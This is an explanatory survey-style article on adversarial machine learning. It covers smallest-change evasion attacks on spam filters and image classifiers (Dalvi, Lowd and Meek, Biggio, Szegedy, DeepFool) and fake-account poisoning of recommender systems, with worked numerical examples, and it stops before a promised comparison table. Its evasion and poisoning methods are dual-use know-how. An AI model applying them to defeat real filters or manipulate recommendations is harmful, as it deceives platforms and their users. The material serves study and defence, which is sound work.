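# Smallest-change adversarial examples for classifiers and fake-user attacks on recommender systems

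## How do classifiers and recommender systems learn, and where can an attacker reach them?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs: Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too faint for people to notice could make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks and defences against them, began before this work on images. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), date its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable.

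Recommender systems, which choose the products, films or posts a website shows each person, mostly face a different kind of attack. The attacker creates fake accounts and uses them to submit ratings or clicks, in order to change what the system shows real users. Researchers call this an injection attack, though the older name is shilling. The two attacks differ because classifiers and recommender systems learn in different ways.

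### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. A toy spam filter, for example, might take two numbers, how often "prize" and "meeting" occur per hundred words of an email, and use the first as the spam score and the second as the legitimate score. An email with the input (2, 1) scores 2 for spam and 1 for legitimate, so the filter outputs "spam". The output switches at the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two scores are equal.

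A classifier computes its scores using adjustable numbers called weights. The toy filter has four weights, 1 and 0 for the spam score and 0 and 1 for the legitimate score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the right class scores well above the others. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. If the email above is spam, the filter gives the right class a probability of e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

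To reduce the loss, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient has one slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. For this email, the slopes are −0.54 and −0.27 for the two spam weights, and +0.54 and +0.27 for the two legitimate weights. Subtracting the gradient from the weights therefore raises the spam weights and lowers the legitimate ones. Doing this once reduces the loss on this email from 0.31 to 0.02. Real training repeats smaller steps of this kind over many examples, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent.

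The same loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. With the weights fixed, its slopes measure how the loss would change if the email were different: −0.27 for "prize" and +0.27 for "meeting". A spammer who wants the filter to fail therefore increases the loss by using "prize" less and "meeting" more. At (1.4, 1.6) the loss has risen to 0.80 and the filter outputs "legitimate".

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side. With θ for the weights, x for the input and y for the correct class, they are:

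- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y);
- attack: hold θ fixed and choose δ, from a set Δ of allowed changes, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

The difference δ between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, in the spam example (−0.6, 0.6).

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Without a limit on the perturbation δ, the attack would be trivial, since the spammer could send a different email. The usual limit is on the perturbation's norm, a measure of its size. Four norms are in common use, and each gives a different value for the same short vector.

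| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ = (3, 0, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count of nonzero entries at 2, but researchers treat it as one. The choice of norm determines which of two perturbations counts as smaller. Compared with the vector in the table, (2, 2, 2, 2) is larger in ℓ0 and ℓ1, with values of 4 and 8, and smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with values of 4 and 2. On an image, a limit of ε on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε, while a limit on ℓ0 lets the attacker change a few pixels completely. Mądry and colleagues stress that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain, and they give slight rotations of a picture as one example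 of a change that a norm limit does not capture.

### Recommending from other people's records

Most of the recommenders in the attack literature use collaborative filtering: they predict what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people, without needing a description of the items. An early system of this type was GroupLens, which Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, built for the discussion groups of Usenet. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and a server predicted how each reader would rate the articles that he or she had not yet seen. The designers assumed that people who had agreed before would probably agree again, and they treated prediction as filling the empty cells of a table. A small invented table shows the method:

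| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The recommender first correlates Ana's ratings with each other person's on the three films they have all rated. Ben's ratings rise and fall with hers (correlation +1), Carla's move in the opposite direction (−1) and Dev's are uncorrelated with hers (0). Each person's average over those films is 3. Ben rated Film 4 two points above that average, and Carla rated it one point below. Weighting these deviations by the correlations gives Ana a predicted rating of 3 + (2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 4.5.

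This is called a neighbour method because it relies on the users whose records are closest to Ana's. Other neighbour methods compare items instead. An item's neighbours are the items that tend to get similar ratings from the same person, so a war film's neighbours might be other war films or films by the same director (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*).

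The subject of their article is matrix factorisation, which became popular through the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. It gives every user u a vector pᵤ and every item i a vector qᵢ, typically with 20 to 100 entries, and predicts the rating as their product, pᵤ · qᵢ. Nobody writes these vectors by hand. The training algorithm finds them by minimising, over all known ratings rᵤᵢ, the sum of

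(rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖²),

where the second term penalises long vectors, so that the model does not fit the known ratings too closely and fail on new ones. The algorithm goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the error and shifts both vectors a little to reduce it.

Suppose a user has the vector (1.5, −0.5) and a film has (2, 1). The predicted rating is 2.5, but the user gave the film a 4. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, one update moves the user to (1.8, −0.35) and the film to about (2.23, 0.93), raising the prediction to 3.7. The film's predicted rating for a second user with the vector (1, 1), who did nothing, also rises from 3 to 3.15. Because everyone's predictions use the same item vectors, a rating from one account changes predictions for people who have had no contact with its owner.

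Star ratings are explicit feedback, because the user states an opinion. Most real systems work with implicit feedback such as purchases, views and clicks, as Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) note in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. The table then holds a 1 where a user clicked and a 0 everywhere else. A 0 does not mean dislike, since the user may never have come across the item. Weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), the main example Tang and colleagues use, therefore fits every cell but weights errors on the 1s more heavily. In one of their experiments, an error on a 1 counted 20 times as much as an error on a 0.

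A website usually sorts items by predicted score and shows each user the first K, called the top-K list, without the scores. An attacker who raises an item from rank 400 to rank 300 therefore gains nothing if the list has ten places. The usual measure is the hit ratio, HR@K, which is the share of users whose top-K list contains a given item. If a film appears in the top ten for 30 of 1,000 users, its HR@10 is 3%. Researchers use the hit ratio to measure both the quality of a recommender and the strength of an attack. To test quality, they hide one item that each user clicked and count how often it appears in that user's list. To test an attack, they count how often the attacker's chosen item appears in real users' lists.

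### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on learning systems by whether they come before or after the model's weights are set. In a test-time attack, or evasion, the attacker alters the input to a finished model, as with the reworded spam email. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the attacker modifies existing training records or inserts new ones. The effect appears only once the operator has trained the model on the altered data.

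*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction between evasion and poisoning to recommenders. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an existing user's history so that a trained model recommends something else to that user. Poisoning means adding fake users before training. Researchers have studied poisoning far more than evasion.

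Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four and can compute every gradient exactly. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders can assume they do to see the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or none of this and can at most send queries to the system and look at the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as that an image classifier takes pixels as input. Attacks that fall between these two are called grey-box.

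The labels "grey-box" and "black-box" are less settled for recommenders, because the training data may be public while the model is secret. Zhao and colleagues class an attacker who collects ratings from Amazon's public pages as grey-box. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) also gives the attacker access to part of the training data, but calls the setting black-box because the model is hidden. Readers therefore can't tell from "black-box" in the title of a recommender attack whether the attacker could see the data.

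Researchers disagree about how much data an attacker can realistically see. Tang and colleagues defend assuming full or partial access by citing Amazon reviews, Twitter follower lists and Quora votes, which were all public when they wrote. *Spattack* (2025) objects that interaction data is often sparse, scattered or protected for privacy, so attacks that need all of it are often unrealistic. Both can be right about different platforms. A shop, for example, publishes its reviews but not the list of pages each customer viewed. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker with much less access, who can send a limited number of queries and see only the top of each ranking.

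An attacker who cannot see inside the real system (the victim model) can train a substitute (the surrogate model) on whatever data is available or on the victim's answers to queries. The attacker prepares the attack with full access to the surrogate's gradients, then uses it on the victim. An attack that still works on the victim is said to transfer. This method began with classifiers and is now standard for recommenders, but it depends on the two models being similar, which the attacker cannot check directly. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) argues that earlier attacks became much less effective when transferred because they relied on one fixed surrogate and ignored how differently the victim might be built.

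### What the attacker can touch

Someone who sends an email or uploads a picture controls the input that a spam filter or image classifier scores, so an attacker does not need to reach the training data. An outsider can attack a recommender through its training data instead. Ana's recommendations depend partly on her own history, which an outsider cannot edit without breaking into her account, but also on a table to which anyone with an account can add a row.

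Resnick and colleagues made this openness a feature of GroupLens, where ratings under a pseudonym counted as much as signed ones. They expected people to rate honestly because dishonest ratings would spoil the rater's own predictions. That is a good incentive for news readers, but not for someone who opens an account only to influence others. By 2009, Koren and colleagues listed users who try to tilt the ratings of certain items among the problems a recommender might face. In the table of films above, adding one new user who copies Ana's ratings of 5, 1 and 3 and gives Film 4 one star would lower Ana's predicted rating for Film 4 from 4.5 to 3.3 without changing her own ratings.

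## Who first asked for the smallest change that flips a decision, and what did they find?

Spam-filter researchers were the first to ask for the smallest change that flips a decision. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and filter designers were updating their filters by hand after each new trick. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. To work out the adversary's best move, they had to find the change that would get a given spam email through with the least effort. Nine years later, two groups used gradients to attack neural networks in a similar way.

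### The cheapest disguise for a spam email

Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which treats each word in an email as a separate piece of evidence. A word counts towards spam if it is more common in spam than in legitimate email, and against it if it is less common. The filter adds up this evidence and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The gap is the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold, and the adversary needs changes that together lower the total by at least that much.

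Dalvi and colleagues gave every possible change to a spam email a cost and looked for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that would make the filter accept the email. They called the resulting email the minimum cost camouflage. This search is already a minimum-norm attack, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. If the spammer can only add words and each added word costs 1, the total cost is the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation.

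With equal costs the search is easy, because the spammer can add the most innocent-looking words first. Unequal costs make it harder. Suppose the gap is 4, each letter costs 1, and three words are available: "syntax" lowers the total by 3, "grammar" by 2 and "colloquium" by 4. "Syntax" lowers the total most per letter, but a spammer who starts with it needs a second word and adds at least 13 letters. "Colloquium" closes the gap with 10. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and Dalvi and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. They rounded the evidence to whole numbers and built the answer up from smaller gaps, which gives a solution as precise as the rounding.

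They tested the attack on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. Before the attack, naive Bayes missed 94 spam emails. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, the classifier missed all 481. It missed 477 when longer words counted more toward the limit, and 408 when the adversary could only replace words with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter the attack. It estimates the probability that each incoming email is a disguised version of another spam email. This filter missed 93 emails when the adversary added words and 164 when the adversary used synonyms. But it relied on the adversary behaving exactly as predicted, and on each side knowing all of the other's costs and benefits. When the two sides took repeated turns, they never settled on fixed strategies. The filter learned that the added words indicated spam, so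 the adversary dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam.

### Attacking a filter by sending it test emails

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real spammer cannot look inside the filter. Their attacker can only send test emails to an account behind it and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. Lowd and Meek then defined what the attacker is looking for. If c(x) = 0 means that classifier c passes x as harmless, and a(x) is what it costs the attacker to use x, the minimal adversarial cost is

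MAC(c, a) = the minimum of a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0.

They measured the cost from a base email xᵃ, the one that makes the best sales pitch:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵃᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1, this is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. In the toy filter of the previous section, the email (2, 1) reaches the decision boundary at a cost of 1, either by using "prize" once less per hundred words or by using "meeting" once more. If cutting "prize" cost three times as much, because it hurts the sales pitch, the spammer would add "meeting".

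For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the cheapest change always involves a single feature if features can take any value. It is the one with the largest weight relative to its cost, since any other feature would buy less for the same money. Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds it in four steps:

- Start from the blocked email and change its features one at a time to match the accepted email. At some point the filter's answer switches, and the feature responsible must have a nonzero weight.
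- Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the email lies just on the accepted side of the boundary.
- From there, change each other feature until the answer switches again. The distance required reveals that feature's weight relative to the first.
- Return to the base email and change only the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost, until the filter accepts the result.

The change that produces this email is at most 1 + ε times as large as the smallest change that works, for any ε the attacker chooses. The number of test emails is polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier.

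Many spam filters only record whether a word is present. An attacker can then change each feature only once, so a disguise usually takes several changes, and learning the weights becomes much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any email scoring above 12. The fourth word matters, because an email with the words weighted 3 and 9 scores exactly 12, and adding the fourth gets it blocked. With a threshold of 11 it would never matter, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11. Deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers has a given sum is a standard NP-complete problem.

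An attacker can still find a good disguise without knowing which words matter. If every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from the accepted email and makes it more like the base email. It undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. When no such step remains, the email has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more than some pair of changes in the current email, and the algorithm would have made that swap.

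Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated attacker could use 23,000 English words. The median disguise changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy classifier. Over half of the disguises were within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes, and none used more than 1.5 times that number, which is better than the guaranteed factor of 2. The attack needed a median of 261,000 test emails against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, but between 9,000 and 25,000 when the attacker used a list of only 1,000 words. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a first word that affected the answer, and Lowd and Meek left these runs out of the other figures.

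Nelson (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, credits Lowd and Meek with first posing the problem of finding a small change that evades a classifier, using few queries. A longer version, Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang's *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), extends the theory to any classifier that divides the inputs into two sets, one of which is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). An attacker can then search directly for a slightly changed input that the classifier accepts, without reconstructing the boundary. The theory covers some classifiers with curved boundaries, but not neural networks in general.

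### Following the gradient past a nonlinear classifier

Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. The detector was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples, and Šrndić and Laskov suggested that its nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack mostly failed because it was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one.

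Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented a more general attack at a conference in 2013 (the online copy dates from 2017). Their classifier has a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance such as the ℓ1 norm. This is a fixed-budget attack, a search for the most damaging perturbation no larger than a set size. Biggio and colleagues considered stopping as soon as the input crossed the boundary, but rejected this because the defender could undo it by moving the threshold slightly. The algorithm computes the gradient of g with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that lowers g, and moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region if it has gone too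 far. It repeats this until g stops falling. It works on any classifier whose score has a usable gradient, including nonlinear SVMs and neural networks.

They first showed the attack on images of handwritten digits, using a linear SVM that distinguished 3s from 7s. The attack made the SVM classify a 3 as a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by its counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content can break a PDF file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to fool a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight until that keyword's count reached a cap of 100, then moved to the next. Lowd and Meek's attacker does the same when features can take any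 value. The nonlinear SVM was harder to fool, and a neural network with one hidden layer seemed much harder still.

Biggio and colleagues found that the neural network had seemed robust because the attack was weak. The network's score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. They added a term to the objective that rewards inputs near known legitimate files. This gave the search a direction to follow where the score was flat, and many more attacks on the network succeeded. But the term made attacks on the linear SVM less efficient, because it led them along a less direct path.

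They also tested an attacker who knew the type of classifier and the features, but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 other files, labeled them with the real detector and trained a surrogate model on the results. Attacks prepared on the surrogate worked almost as often as those prepared on the detector itself.

### The closest image with the wrong label

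In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what deep neural networks learn. Half of the paper is about whether individual units have a meaning. In the other half, they test what most researchers assumed, that a network that recognises an image will also recognise any almost identical image. They searched for exceptions and named the ones they found "adversarial examples".

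For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, they posed the problem

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

They wrote r for the perturbation δ. The first condition requires the classifier to give the perturbed image the wrong label l, and the second requires that image to be valid. The solution gives the closest image to x that the classifier labels l. Repeating the search for every wrong label and keeping the shortest perturbation would give the closest misclassified image.

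The condition f(x + δ) = l is hard to handle, because a label either changes or does not, and so it gives the search no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is small when the classifier is confident in the wrong label l, so the sum is small when the perturbation is short and the classifier is fooled. The number c sets the balance between the two. They searched over values of c, and for each one they minimised the sum with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its limits. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, so it takes better steps than plain gradient descent.

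They described this last step as a search for the minimum c for which the classifier gives the label l, which is a slip. Because c multiplies the norm, a small c penalizes long perturbations only lightly, and the shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c that still works. In one dimension, for example, suppose the classifier switches to label l once δ exceeds 1, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(1−δ)). The best δ for a given c is then 1 + ln(1/c − 1), which decreases as c grows.

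| c | Best δ | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.60 | yes |
| 0.1 | 3.20 | yes |
| 0.4 | 1.41 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | no |

The smallest value of c in the table gives a perturbation more than five times as long as necessary. Values just under 0.5 give a δ just over 1, which is the right answer. "Minimum c" would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead, as it does in the later attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). When Carlini and Wagner restate the original method, they avoid the problem by searching for the c that yields the smallest distance. The slip is probably only in the wording, since the published perturbations are very small.

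Even with the right c, the result is approximate. Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex. But a neural network's loss can have many local minima, and L-BFGS stops at whichever one it reaches. The length of the change it finds is therefore an upper limit on the length of the smallest change, and later algorithms found shorter changes.

### How small the changes were

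Szegedy and colleagues report that, for every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so it does not grow with the size of the image as the ℓ2 norm does. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as in their other experiments, this is less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

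They took more detailed measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For six classifiers, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images down to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 1.6 to 3.9 in the ℓ2 norm. Being accurate on unaltered images did not protect a classifier. The lowest figure was for a neural network that misread only 1.64% of unaltered test digits, while the highest was for a linear classifier that they had trained with an extreme penalty on large weights and that misread 20% of them.

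Random changes did far less harm. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly 16 times as large as the adversarial distortions they showed beside it. The digits became barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. A perturbation's direction therefore matters much more than its size. This helps explain why ordinary testing had not revealed the problem, since sampling random images near a given one would almost never produce an adversarial example.

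Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could stretch a change in its input, to see how such small changes could have large effects. The limits for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A tiny change therefore has plenty of room to grow on its way through the network, but they point out that these are upper limits and don't prove that any change grows that much. Small limits would have been more informative, because they would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist within a certain distance.

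They also tried training on adversarial examples. A small network trained this way misread less than 1.2% of test digits, compared with 1.6% for one trained with only a penalty on large weights. They saw a gain only when they also altered the outputs of the network's inner layers, and called the result preliminary. The general approach, adversarial training, became one of the main defences, and NIST's 2025 terminology of attacks still lists it among the three most promising, along with averaging a model's answers over random noise and formally verifying its output. By then researchers had found that adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

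### The same examples fool other models

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that some of the examples made for one network also fooled networks that had played no part in the search. They had expected the exact perturbation to depend on chance details of one training run. The table shows the share of training digits that each of some of their MNIST classifiers misread. The linear classifier in the first column of numbers had only a weak penalty on its weights.

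| Digits altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Network, 100 units per layer | Network, 200 units per layer | Autoencoder-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, extreme penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network, 100 units per layer | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network, 200 units per layer | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
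| Autoencoder-based | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None (unaltered digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

The figures of 100% arise because the search continued until the classifier got every digit wrong. The other figures vary widely. Examples made for the linear classifier with a weak penalty hardly affected the neural networks, while those made for the linear classifier with an extreme penalty fooled them almost half the time. The changes made under the extreme penalty are more than twice as large, but size alone does not explain the difference, since random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused at most 5% errors on the same two networks.

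All of these classifiers were trained on the same images, which might have given them the same weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. They altered test digits to fool a network trained on the first half, then tested them on a network of the same design trained on the second. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.1% of unaltered test digits. A network of a different design trained on the first half misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits.

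These rates are modest, but they rose sharply when the researchers enlarged the same perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1. The network trained on the other half of the data then misread 43% of the digits, and the one trained on the same half misread 98%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%. This is probably because the smallest perturbation stops just past one model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary lies in a slightly different place. An attacker who wants an example to transfer is therefore better off using a perturbation larger than the minimum.

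Researchers can still only partly explain why transfer happens. NIST cites evidence that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. It also cites Demontis and colleagues, who found that success depends mainly on how vulnerable the victim model is and how complex the surrogate model is.

### Who deserves the credit

Many accounts start with Szegedy and colleagues. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a Carnegie Mellon University reading group, calls their paper the first on adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner credit them with first pointing out that such examples exist. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and said it had helped start research on adversarial attacks and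 defences.

Biggio and Roli, who date the field to 2004, call the later starting date a misconception. They argue that deep learning researchers rediscovered much that the security community already knew. Biggio has a personal interest in this claim, as lead author of the 2013 paper on gradient attacks, but the publication record supports the main point. Minimum cost camouflage, from 2004, and minimal adversarial cost, from 2005, both define the smallest change that flips a decision. NIST also credits the earlier work and goes back further, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li.

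Credit for using gradients is harder to assign to one group. Biggio and colleagues presented their attack at a conference in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues first posted their paper on 21 December of that year. Biggio and Roli regard the discoveries as independent, as does NIST. Biggio's group looked for the most confident mistake within a limit on the size of the change, while Szegedy's looked for the smallest change that would cause a mistake.

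Two of Biggio and Roli's claims need qualifying. They say the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial digits against nonlinear classifiers, but its digit experiment attacked a linear SVM, and only its PDF experiments attacked nonlinear classifiers. They also say it was the first to demonstrate that adversarial examples transfer. That is fair for transfer from a surrogate of the same type as the target but trained on different data, which is what Biggio and colleagues tested. Szegedy and colleagues went further and showed transfer between models of different designs.

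Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show how small the change could be for a deep network that recognises photographs. The spam researchers had no reason to be surprised when filters failed, because real adversaries were already beating the filters they studied. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had expected that turning one object into another would require visible changes to its shape or background.

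## How is the smallest change computed?

Lowd and Meek could compute a nearly optimal disguise for a spam email because their filter was linear. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks and that exact methods are too slow for networks of ordinary size. Researchers therefore use approximate methods. Many treat the network as linear near the current input, solve that easier problem, move to the solution and repeat.

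### Two versions of the problem

Take an input x with m entries between 0 and 1, and call its correct class y. A minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

A fixed-budget attack solves

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Both of these are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack, like the one Szegedy and colleagues described, requires one particular wrong class.

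A fixed-budget attack tests whether some perturbation of size ε or less fools the classifier. Running it on a set of test inputs gives the robust accuracy at ε, which is the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input instead, and an input withstands a budget of ε exactly when its distance is greater than ε. One list of distances therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong before any attack, so that its distance is 0, and the smallest perturbations for the other three have sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

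| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images still classified correctly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

With a fixed-budget attack, each column would need a separate run.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier computes the score f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 3 and outputs one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. At the point (2, 1) the score is 5. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so the attacker needs this sum to equal −5 to reach the decision boundary. Ignoring any limits on the entries, the smallest perturbations are:

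| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Size | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (1.4, 1.8) |
| ℓ∞ | (−5/7, 5/7) | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (1.29, 1.71) |
| ℓ1 | (0, 5/4) | 5/4 = 1.25 | (2, 2.25) |

Under ℓ2, the attacker moves at right angles to the boundary. Under ℓ∞, changing a second entry by as much as the first doesn't increase the size of the overall change, so the attacker changes both by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. Under ℓ1, a unit of change counts the same in every entry, so the attacker changes only the entry with the largest weight, as in Lowd and Meek's attack. In each case, a slightly larger change takes the point across the boundary.

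The general rule is

smallest size in ℓp = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here w is the list of weights, (3, −4), and ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The weights have norm 5 in ℓ2, 7 in ℓ1 and 4 in ℓ∞, so the smallest perturbation has size 5/5 in ℓ2, 5/7 in ℓ∞ and 5/4 in ℓ1. The rule follows from Hölder's inequality, by which |w · δ| is at most ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p. A perturbation with ℓp size below |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q therefore cannot bring the score to zero.

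With more than two classes, the attacker applies the rule to the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score, then moves the input toward the nearest boundary.

### DeepFool repeats the linear solution

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this rule to neural networks. Their algorithm has four steps:

- Compute every class's score at the current image, and the gradient of each score with respect to the image.
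- Treat the scores as linear, with the gradients as weights, and use the rule to find the nearest class boundary.
- Move the image to that estimated boundary.
- Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

Because the search often ends on the boundary itself, they finally multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

A small example shows how fast this is and where it goes wrong. The score is f(x) = x₁² − x₂, whose decision boundary is a parabola, and the starting point is (2, 0).

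| Step | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | 4 |
| 1 | (1.06, 0.24) | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.40) | 0.12 |
| 3 | (0.66, 0.44) | 0.003 |

After three steps, DeepFool has practically reached the boundary, at a point 1.41 from the start. The nearest point on the parabola, (0.84, 0.70), is only 1.36 away. DeepFool misses it because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, regardless of the total perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

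They compared it with the method of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm.

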